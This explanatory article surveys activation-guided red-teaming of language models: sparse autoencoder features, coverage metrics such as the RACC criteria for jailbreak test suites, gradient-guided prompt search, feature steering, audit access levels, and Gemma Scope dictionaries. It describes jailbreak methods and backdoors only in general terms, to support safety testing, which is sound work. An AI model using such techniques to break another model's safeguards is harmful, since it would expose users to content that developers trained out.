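# Access to Model Internals and Activation-Guided Red-Teaming by Outside Testers

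## What activation-guided testing needs from a model

Red-teaming is the practice of searching for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that someone can fix the problem before it does harm. To red-team a large language model (a program that continues text, and so can answer questions or write code), a tester sends it a prompt and checks whether the reply gives instructions for a weapon, repeats private data, or does something else the developer tried to train out of the model. A prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals is a jailbreak. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and external testers, meaning people and organisations outside the developer, do some of it too.

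Most red-teaming relies only on the model's replies, so a tester who has sent ten thousand prompts without finding a failure cannot easily tell whether those prompts tried many different things or the same thing in different words. In activation-guided red-teaming, the tester also looks at the activations each prompt produces inside the model and uses them to decide which prompts to keep or change. This requires some access to the model's internals, which for the leading commercial models are on the developer's servers. The amount of access needed varies considerably from one step of the method to the next.

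### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it based on the tokens that came before. The numbers at any given layer are the model's activations, and they change with every prompt. The weights are numbers set by training that stay the same for every prompt and determine how each layer updates the list. Anyone with the weights can run the model and compute every activation, but someone with only the activations for a few thousand prompts cannot run it.

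Single activations are hard to interpret. The usual explanation, which Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, summarise, is that a model represents far more features of its input than it has numbers to store them in, so each feature becomes a direction that cuts across many numbers and overlaps with other directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, shallow network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes the activation x of one token, a list of d numbers, and encodes it as a list z of k numbers, where k is much larger than d and nearly all the entries of z are zero:

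z = ReLU(E x + b)

From z it then rebuilds an approximation of the original activation:

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices (the encoder and the decoder), b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the k entries of z is a feature, and its value is the strength of that feature on that token. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

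The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ, which favors solutions with few active features. Without this penalty, a network this wide could copy x through, and nobody would learn anything from z. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one matrix for both directions, so that D is E transposed, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) penalizes the number of non-zero features instead of their sum. Researchers often call the trained SAE a dictionary and its features the entries.

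Training uses no human labels. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by running the model over a large body of text and looking at the passages where each feature is strongest. One feature might respond to legal language, another to insults. Each label is a guess from examples, and Cardoso and colleagues point out one way it can be wrong. If two properties often occur together in the searched text, such as a topic and the language people write about it in, the examples cannot show which one the feature responds to.

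### Coverage of a set of prompts

Programmers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise, for instance by counting the lines of code that run at least once. Researchers adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a fixed threshold. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that there are too many raw neurons and that most are irrelevant to safety, so they count concept directions instead. Testers who have a feature dictionary would naturally count its features.

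Let T be a set of prompts and k the number of features in the dictionary. For a prompt p, let z_i(p) be the highest value that feature i reaches on any token of p, and let δ_i be the threshold above which the feature counts as active. Then

coverage(T) = (number of features i with z_i(p) > δ_i for at least one p in T) / k

Take a dictionary with only eight features, and three prompts that a tester adds one after another.

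| Prompt added | Features it sets off | New features | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2/8 |
| B | 1, 4, 6 | 6 | 3/8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4/8 |

C activates only one feature but adds as much coverage as B, which activates three. The tester then has a program reword or combine these prompts, run each new candidate through the model and the dictionary, and keep a candidate only if it activates a feature that no kept prompt has activated. A candidate D that activates 4 and 6 is discarded because both are already covered. A candidate E that activates 4 and 7 is kept because 7 is new. Coverage rises to 5/8, and the next round of rewording can start from E as well. The order in which prompts are tested slightly affects which ones are kept. If the tester had begun with B, A would have added nothing, and B and C alone would have reached 4/8. To keep the test set small, it helps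 to go back at the end and repeatedly pick the prompt that adds the most new features.

A tester can also target features that existing prompts don't activate, instead of relying on chance rewordings to reach them. Li and colleagues do this to produce training data. They list the features that a reference collection of texts activates and their own dataset does not, then give a text-generating model the description of one missing feature at a time. They use the SAE to score how strongly each generated text activates that feature. They then give the generator one strongly activating text and one weakly activating text as examples, and keep only the texts from the next batch that score above a threshold. For red-teaming, the same process would produce adversarial prompts, and someone would also have to judge the tested model's replies.

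For the denominator, Li and colleagues use only the features that a language model has judged relevant to the task and that the reference texts activate, rather than the whole dictionary. If in the example those were features 2, 4, 6 and 7, prompts A to C would score 3/4 instead of 4/8. Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid, because many dictionaries contain features that almost nothing activates. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that several SAEs trained on the first layer passed 0.99 coverage after roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts, while SAEs on deeper layers stayed lower, a pattern that fits rare or dead features.

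Coverage also depends on which features are in the SAE's dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that an SAE cannot reliably recover a concept that was absent or very rare in the activations it was trained on, and a prompt cannot raise the score by activating a feature the dictionary lacks. This is a problem for red-teaming, where the rare concepts may be the ones that matter. A high score also does not mean that the model misbehaved, since all three prompts in the example could have drawn harmless replies. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their coverage measure and the performance of models trained on the texts, but this is weak evidence about how many failures a set of attacks will find.

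### Degrees of access

Papers on AI audits classify access by how much of the system a tester can see, using terms from software security. Later work mostly cites the version in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, a tester can only design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as activations or its probabilities for possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change in one place would change a result elsewhere), and lets the tester fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The paper also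 defines an intermediate category, de facto white-box access, in which a tester can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

The case against purely black-box audits starts with the size of the input space. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter, and these tend to miss jailbreaks, backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model) and other failures outside the usual test sets. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can show that a model has no failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

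A tester with access to a model's internals can use gradients to build stronger attacks, and can change activations directly to expose failures that are hard to reach through text. The tester can also check whether the model represents something at all. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, here a model's habit of pandering to the user's politics. Black-box testing could only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. If a classifier trained on the model's internal representations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much better evidence that the model does not treat them differently.

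The paper by Casper and colleagues is a survey and position paper, and it does not measure how many more failures an audit finds with internals than without. It acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models compare well with white-box ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, because repeated queries show how the system behaves in practice. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, who argue only that the minimum is not enough. The objection that matters to developers is that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this dispute as unresolved in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

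Much of that dispute doesn't matter for coverage, though. The strongest parts of Casper and colleagues' case rest on gradients, altered activations and fine-tuning, and a tester who only wants to know which features a prompt activates needs none of these.

Papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Reading activations is grey-box access by Casper and colleagues' definition, yet their table of techniques marks interpretability work as impossible with grey-box access, apparently because the grey column there stands mainly for access to word probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts read-only activations as grey-box access, along with fine-tuning on custom data. It reserves "white-box" for testers who can change internal states, see gradients and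 fine-tune towards an objective of their own. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's written-out reasoning, the raw scores behind its word probabilities, and internal logs as examples of grey-box access, but not activations. Wei and colleagues call their coverage criteria white-box, although computing them only requires reading the model's hidden states. Goyal and colleagues number the levels instead, with 0 for the output alone, 1 for word probabilities, 2 for the last hidden layer, and so on inward to the first. Readers who see "white-box" in an audit report therefore have to ask which operations the tester could perform.

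### What each step needs

Sorting by operation gives a clearer picture than sorting by colour. The right-hand column applies the definitions of Casper and colleagues.

| Step | Least access it needs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring coverage | A list of active features for each prompt | Grey-box |
| Training a dictionary | Activations in bulk | Grey-box |
| Gradient-guided search for prompts | Gradients | De facto white-box |
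| Steering | Writing to activations while the model runs | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a training interface | De facto white-box |

SAE developers typically train the dictionary on activations from hundreds of millions to billions of tokens, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A model developer may be unwilling to share that many, even if it would readily share activations from a few thousand prompts. The same paper compared training sets of 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that reconstruction often became good early, while the features kept becoming more reproducible with more data. A tester who trains on less data could therefore end up with features that a second training run would not find again, and with a coverage figure that is equally hard to reproduce.

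A tester who wants a prompt that activates one particular feature can use gradient-guided search. Cardoso and colleagues describe the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which came out of jailbreak research. The program starts from a random prompt and estimates from the gradient how swapping each token for another would change the feature's activation. It then draws a batch of candidates from the most promising swaps, runs them all, keeps the best and repeats. Their own method, ADAPT, combines these swaps with others that need no gradient. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a single optimisation run took about 80 seconds on one GPU, so searching a dictionary of 16,000 features one by one would take roughly 15 days.

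Beam search can find prompts that strongly activate a feature without using gradients. It extends many prompts at once with likely next tokens, scores each by how strongly it activates the feature, and keeps the best. This takes only forward runs of the model, so a tester who can see feature strengths and token probabilities could do it.

Steering tests how a feature affects behaviour. The tester encodes an activation, sets one entry of z to a chosen value, and lets the model continue from the edited activation. *Steering LLMs?* describes this as clamping the feature. A red-teamer could use it to check whether a suspicious feature causes the bad replies or only occurs alongside them, which reading activations alone cannot show.

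Developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, although it sounds like the most intrusive item on the list. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5, which let customers train the model on their own data without seeing its weights.

Coverage scoring needs the least access. It requires read access to activations and a dictionary trained on them, but not the weights. Testers might receive the raw activations and run the dictionary themselves, or the developer might run both the model and the dictionary and send back only feature numbers ({1, 4}, {1, 4, 6} and {2} in the toy example). The second arrangement reveals much less about the model but requires testers to trust the developer's dictionary and thresholds.

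An interface of this second sort exists, at least for research. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, includes a tool that shows an AI auditor which SAE features are active in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 50 prompts. The auditor gets the features with short explanations but has no direct access to activations. However, the prompts are fixed in advance, and filters remove features that look merely syntactic and token positions whose features are not coherent. An auditor with only this tool could not choose prompts by coverage or compute the figure. To allow both, the interface would have to accept the tester's own prompts and return every feature above its threshold.

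## Coverage testing with the weights in hand: the RACC criteria

Wei and colleagues at Peking University developed RACC, a set of six coverage criteria, on open-weight models. They first circulated it in February 2026 under the name RACA. The criteria are meant to distinguish a thorough set of harmful test prompts from a repetitive one, and "safety" here means only whether a model resists requests for harmful content. RACC takes its concepts from about a hundred prompts instead of a sparse autoencoder, so it needs far fewer activations than a method that starts by training a dictionary.

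### From harmful prompts to concept directions

The hundred prompts make up the calibration set. Wei and colleagues drew them evenly from the categories of a public benchmark of harmful requests, and suggest that in practice experts would pick prompts to represent the safety rules under test. The tester runs each prompt through the model and saves the model's activations at a chosen layer. Wei and colleagues used layers 15 to 18 of 32, because earlier research had found that middle layers carry rich information about meaning. They averaged the coverage scores from the four layers.

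Each layer yields one vector h(x) for every calibration prompt x. Let μ0 be the average of these vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction v_1 along which the vectors differ most from one another, then the direction v_2, at right angles to the first, that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Wei and colleagues keep the first 64. For any new prompt x, the concept score on direction j is

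f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ0)

This is the prompt's distance from the calibration average, measured along direction j. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ0 = (1, 1) and v_1 = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with h(x) = (5, 5) would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6.

All the calibration prompts are harmful, so the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from each other, not how they differ from harmless ones. Subject matter is one obvious difference. On Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, Wei and colleagues found that the top-scoring prompts on five of the first ten directions had recognisable themes: deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The prompts grouped under deception came from two separate categories in the benchmark.

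### Six ways of counting

Every RACC criterion is a coverage fraction, and the six differ in what they treat as a unit to be covered.

| Criterion | A unit is covered when | Units | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Feature Coverage (SFC) | Some prompt has f_j(x) > ε | 64 directions | ε = 5.0 |
| Top-K Feature Coverage (TKFC) | Direction j is among the k strongest for some prompt | 64 directions | k = 2 |
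| Feature Intensity Coverage (FIC) | Some prompt's score on direction j falls within the band | 10 bands for each direction | 10 bands |
| Semantic Cluster Coverage (SCC) | Some prompt lies nearer to this cluster's centre than to any other | 32 clusters | 32 clusters |
| Pairwise Concept Coverage (PCC) | Some prompt has both f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε | 2,016 pairs of directions | ε = 2.5 |
| Cluster Boundary Coverage (CBC) | Some prompt nearest to this centre is still more than δ away from it | 32 clusters | δ = 8.0 |

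The first three criteria measure one direction at a time, and the last three measure combinations. For the two cluster criteria, the tester treats a prompt's 64 scores as the coordinates of a point and groups the calibration prompts into 32 clusters with k-means, which places each cluster's centre at the average of its points. CBC is meant to detect prompts that fall in the sparse areas between clusters, where Wei and colleagues expect successful attacks to be more common. Their first version of CBC measured the share of test prompts in these areas, and the revised version counts clusters.

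A single prompt can cover many pairs. One of the paper's example prompts scores above 2.5 on 24 directions and so covers 276 of the 2,016 pairs, or about 14%. It asks the model how it protects user data from hackers, which is not a harmful request.

The fixed thresholds do not suit every model. On Qwen-2.5-7b, the initial test prompts already covered 99% to 100% of the units for SFC and PCC, so coverage on these two criteria could hardly increase. Wei and colleagues offer a variant, AdaRACC, that sets the thresholds from the calibration scores, for example at their 90th percentile. They report its results only for Vicuna.

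### Tests with known answers

To check the criteria, Wei and colleagues built test suites whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used three open chat models of about seven billion parameters (Vicuna-7b, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-2.5-7b) and two benchmarks of harmful prompts: SorryBench, with more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, with thousands of prompts in 10 categories. They started with a plain suite of harmful requests that did not overlap with the calibration set, then added more harmful prompts, rephrasings of existing prompts, harmless instructions, or jailbreak prompts that had worked. In a second series, they kept the suite size fixed and replaced some of the plain prompts.

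Under a good criterion, coverage should rise most when successful jailbreaks are added to the suite, somewhat less for ordinary harmful prompts, and barely at all for rephrasings and harmless instructions. It should fall when rephrasings or harmless instructions replace harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues also ran five older neuron-level criteria for comparison. The table gives the change from the plain suite, averaged over the three models and all criteria in each group.

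| Change to the plain suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Add rephrasings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Add successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Replace with rephrasings | −7.0% | −0.6% | −8.3% | +6.7% |
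| Replace with harmless prompts | −4.9% | +16.8% | −9.6% | +30.4% |
| Replace with successful jailbreaks | +3.3% | +1.6% | +11.3% | +0.7% |

The two groups of criteria differ most clearly on harmless prompts, which raised neuron-level coverage more than anything else did, presumably because everyday instructions use parts of the model that harmful requests do not. A tester who relied on neuron coverage could therefore improve the score by adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes. Relative changes exaggerate this effect because one neuron-level criterion starts at about 1% coverage on SorryBench, where a small absolute gain is a large percentage increase.

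Other work suggests that neuron-level criteria are fairly easy to satisfy. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) slightly altered texts that language models had classified correctly, then compared the altered texts that caused errors with those that did not. The error-causing texts raised neuron coverage only 0.32% more than the others, so coverage was mostly responding to new input. Ordinary text alone had already brought the most basic criterion close to its ceiling, and at the lowest threshold it had activated every neuron in one model, BERT. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) was more positive, and reported that a detector based on neuron coverage distinguished jailbreaks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. The two results are compatible, because a detector can learn which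 pattern of activity goes with jailbreaks, while a coverage total only counts how much activity there has been.

The evidence that RACC responds specifically to jailbreaks is much weaker than the evidence that it ignores harmless prompts. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks added 7.7% to coverage and ordinary harmful prompts added 5.8%. Jailbreaks also added more under the neuron-level criteria. On Vicuna alone, the RACC figures were 7.63% and 7.62%. In the paper's two other reports of Vicuna on SorryBench at default settings, jailbreaks lead by 4.4 and 0.3 percentage points, so the variation between runs is larger than much of the measured difference.

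Wei and colleagues also varied each criterion's main setting on Vicuna. Jailbreaks usually added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts, although the paper says they consistently added more. Of the 36 combinations of benchmark and fixed setting, jailbreaks added less in 29, the same in 3 and more in 4. With SFC at its default threshold on SorryBench, ordinary harmful prompts added 3.24% and jailbreaks added nothing. Harmless prompts still added little in nearly all of these runs.

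RACC coverage rises with the variety of topics in a suite. Wei and colleagues drew suites of 100 prompts from two, five or ten ORBench categories. Compared with the two-category suites, average RACC coverage was 21% higher with five categories and 52% higher with ten, while average neuron-level coverage changed by −4% and +1%. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a tester who wants to know whether ten thousand prompts cover many subjects or only a few.

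### Ranking prompts by coverage

Wei and colleagues tried two practical uses for the criteria. The first was ranking a large pool of candidate prompts so that a tester can run the worthwhile ones first. Half of the pool consisted of rephrasings and harmless instructions. They split the pool into batches and ranked these by how much coverage each added to a fixed starting set. Halfway down the ranking, the valid ratio on SorryBench was 0.70 for the average of all six RACC criteria and 0.75 for the three single-direction criteria, compared with 0.25 for the neuron-level criteria. On ORBench it was 0.67 for all six and 0.38 for the neuron-level criteria.

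Since half the pool was valid, a random order would score about 0.5 on this measure. RACC is clearly better than chance, but the neuron-level ranking is worse than chance, which makes the gap between them look more impressive than it is. Reversing the neuron-level ranking would give scores of 0.75 on SorryBench and 0.62 on ORBench, close to RACC's results.

The second use, which is closer to red-teaming, is to find successful jailbreaks early and across as many categories of harm as possible. The pool contained jailbreak attempts on SorryBench, 70% of which had failed. After half of the batches, rankings by RACC had found between 110 and 115 successful attempts on average, compared with 89 for the neuron-level ranking. The single-direction criteria had reached 38 of the benchmark's 44 categories, and the neuron-level ranking 33. The advantage varied by model and was small on Llama-2, where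 the combination criteria found 74 successes and the neuron-level criteria 72.

### What the method reads from the model

RACC reads very little from the model, and all of it is of one kind.

| Step | Internal quantity needed | What a tester who sees only replies lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the calibration prompts | None | Nothing |
| Compute μ0, the 64 directions and the 32 cluster centres | Hidden states at layers 15–18 for 100 prompts | The hidden states, and possibly the number of layers |
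| Set the thresholds | Concept scores of the calibration prompts | The scores |
| Score a test suite | Hidden states at the same layers for every test prompt | The hidden states, or the 64 scores per layer that would replace them |
| Compute the six criteria | Concept scores of the test prompts | The scores |
| Check whether a jailbreak worked | None | Nothing |

At the default settings, the method reads one hidden state per prompt at each of four layers. Calibration takes 400 of these vectors, and scoring a suite of a thousand prompts takes another 4,000. The method does not use gradients, word probabilities or the model's training data, and it does not change activations.

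A tester of a closed model can therefore write the calibration set and judge the replies, but cannot carry out the steps in between. Wei and colleagues note that their approach does not work on commercial interfaces that don't expose hidden states. As with dictionary features, a developer could solve this by returning either the vectors or the concept scores. Because the tester would still choose the calibration set, they would also decide which concepts count, which they cannot do when the developer supplies a finished dictionary. However, the developer would see every prompt.

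A hundred vectors per layer give at most 99 directions, while a dictionary has thousands of features, and a direction may not stand for a single concept. The size of the calibration set also matters. With only ten prompts, which can define at most nine directions, jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary harmful prompts (0.7% against 1.7%). With 20 prompts, jailbreaks added more, as expected, and the gap widened at 50 and 100.

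### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC can only measure coverage of concepts that vary across its calibration prompts. To test this, Wei and colleagues grouped the ten ORBench categories into five pairs, calibrated on one pair at a time, and scored suites of 100 prompts from both calibrated categories, one of them, or neither. Compared with suites from both categories, average RACC coverage was 10% lower for suites from one and 25% lower for suites from neither. For the three combination criteria, the drops were 14% and 34%.

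This supports Wei and colleagues' claim that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. It also means that equally harmful prompts score lower when they involve a concept missing from the calibration set, so a tester who discards low-scoring prompts would tend to discard these. The failures an external tester most wants to find are often ones that nobody anticipated, and experts would not have included those in the calibration set.

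One of the paper's examples may show the problem. The prompt that raised FIC the most was a request to create a dangerous virus, and it fell in the lowest band on all 64 directions. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the prompt probes the edge of the model's safety behaviour, where its refusal signal is weakest, but it could equally mean that the 64 directions have little to do with the request.

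Directions like these may also reflect how people phrase harmful requests rather than harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on hidden states to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unseen sets of harmful prompts, for models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the harmful words with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the classifiers still labelled most of the prompts malicious.

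RACC does not classify prompts, so these results do not carry over directly, but they suggest testing whether harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones raise its scores. The harmless instructions in the RACC experiments came from a general-purpose dataset and probably differ from harmful requests in style as well as content. In the main experiments, the calibration and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, which is the favourable case in the study by Wang and colleagues.

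More recent results on whether such directions carry over to new data are less discouraging. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes (small classifiers on hidden states) for three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and tested them on datasets left out of training. They measured how often a malicious prompt ranked above a benign one, where 0.5 is chance. A malicious direction learned from some sources scored 0.93 on an unseen source for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-12B scored only 0.74, but reached 0.93 when they added a short instruction to classify the message and read the hidden state at the end of it. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect real harmfulness. Their measure also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas SFC, PCC and CBC depend on fixed cut-offs, which can fail on new data even if the order stays the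 same.

How RACC would behave on a frontier model is unknown. The largest model that Wei and colleagues tested was Vicuna-13b, and they list much larger models as an open question. On Vicuna-13b, harmless prompts again added little (0.1% on SorryBench and 1.3% on ORBench), but on ORBench jailbreaks added only 0.1 percentage points more than ordinary harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did worse on unseen harmful prompts with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion-parameter version. RACC also scores only the prompt. If a model starts to misbehave late in a long conversation, or while it carries out a task as an agent, the opening prompt's hidden state may not reveal it.

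## Gemma Scope: who can train the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder gives a tester a much longer list of concepts than RACC's 64 directions, but someone has to train it first. Google DeepMind has published the details of this training in two releases called Gemma Scope, which cover its open-weight Gemma models.

### Open and closed dictionaries

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters) and for three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. In the two smaller models, the team trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each token by itself, and the residual stream, the running total that both steps add to. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features between them,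 though many probably overlap. Each SAE has between 16,000 and a million features. Most come in several versions that differ in how many features are active per token, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. Training took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base version (trained only to continue text) and the chat version. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs with 16,000 and 262,000 features for each layer, and residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features for four layers of each model. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a feed-forward step computes.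 Google DeepMind's release statement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters.

Before Gemma Scope, the largest dictionaries came from companies working on their own closed models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and released code and SAEs for open-source models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs for Anthropic on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start to misbehave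 broadly after training on narrow bad examples. It uses a later OpenAI dictionary with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from 136 billion tokens at the middle layer of GPT-4o.

| Dictionary | Target model | Layers | Most features in one SAE | Target's weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 1 million | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 1 million | Yes |
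| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-4 | One | 16 million | No |
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | 34 million | No |
| OpenAI (2025) | GPT-4o | Middle | 2.1 million | No |

The open releases of 2026 are smaller, but they come from more places. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at Alibaba on the chat versions of the Qwen3 models. They covered every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and the first nine layers of the 8B model, using 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, and promised the code and weights within months. Another group released Qwen-Scope, a separate set for the same model family, at about the same time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds a set of transcoders under the MIT licence and lists others that individual researchers have published for Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Not all of these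 have an open licence, and the paper's researchers had to ask for permission for one set.

### What training takes

Training starts with running the target model over a large body of text and saving one activation vector per token at the chosen layer. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest SAEs, 16 billion for the largest and 8 billion for the rest. For one position within one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion vectors take up about 100 tebibytes. Researchers usually train several versions on the same data, and Lieberum and colleagues found that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

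Training the SAE itself takes fairly little compute. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens through an SAE with 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day if the disks can supply more than a gibibyte of activations per second. According to Templeton and colleagues, the compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a dictionary with 34 million features needs about 32 times as much as one with a million for the same number of steps.

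Researchers also train SAEs on much less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared a new design with ordinary SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Those activations fit in half a terabyte at 32-bit precision. A university group could therefore train a dictionary for one layer of an open model, though features learned from so little data may not be very reproducible.

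Training a dictionary starts with generating the model's activations. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, so a larger budget doesn't help an outside tester with this step.

The work also doesn't end with one dictionary, because developers keep training their models. Lieberum and colleagues tested how well SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B work on its chat version. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model's predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat model, although the reconstruction error looked less favorable. They guess that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on next-word prediction. If that's right, a red-teamer should worry about the few new features, since developers typically teach a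 model to refuse during chat training.

McDougall and colleagues started their chat SAEs from the base SAEs and fine-tuned them on the chat models' own responses, which takes less compute than training from scratch. OpenAI applied its GPT-4o dictionary, trained on the base model, directly to versions trained further. An external tester could also reuse a dictionary this way and measure its reconstruction error at each new checkpoint, but would still need fresh activations from that checkpoint.

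### How the dictionary changes the score

The number of features is the most obvious influence on coverage. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens. Their dead-feature counts show how much of each dictionary a very large reference set activates.

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Active at least once | Coverage by the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
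| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 98% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 65% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | 35% |

Ten million tokens would make a hundred thousand prompts of a hundred tokens each, many more than most red-teaming suites contain. The same text scores 98% or 35% depending on the dictionary, although the lower-scoring dictionary picked out eleven times as many features. A better training recipe can also change the figure. Gao and colleagues reported few dead features even in a dictionary of 16 million. The gap between first-layer and deeper SAEs mentioned earlier suggests that the layer matters too.

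A tester could leave dead features out of the denominator, but they are hard to tell apart from rare ones. Lieberum and colleagues measured how often features fired over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most features fired less often as the SAE got wider. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* used 200 short Wikipedia passages and excluded features that fired on fewer than 20 of them, because estimates from so few examples are unreliable. That rule is sensible for steering a model towards medical or legal text, but in a red-teaming suite it would probably remove any feature for nerve agents.

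At the other extreme, some features fire on a large share of all tokens, so almost any prompt covers them. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty that eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens. Their SAEs also come in versions with about 10 to 150 active features per token, and the same prompts will usually cover a larger share of the features in versions with more active per token.

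Wider SAEs also tend to split features. A wide SAE may have several features for the subtypes of a broad concept where a narrow one has a single feature. Suppose a narrow SAE has four features (weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm) and a wider one replaces "weapons" with guns, explosives, knives, poisons and ammunition, for a total of eight. Suite A has one prompt each about guns, drugs and fraud, and suite B has one prompt about each of the five kinds of weapon.

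| Suite | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A: guns, drugs, fraud | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| B: five kinds of weapon | 1/4 | 5/8 |

The two dictionaries rank the suites in opposite orders. Which ranking to use depends on whether the tester cares more about different kinds of harm or about variety within one kind. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty pushes wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of features they already have. If so, some of the extra units do not represent new concepts.

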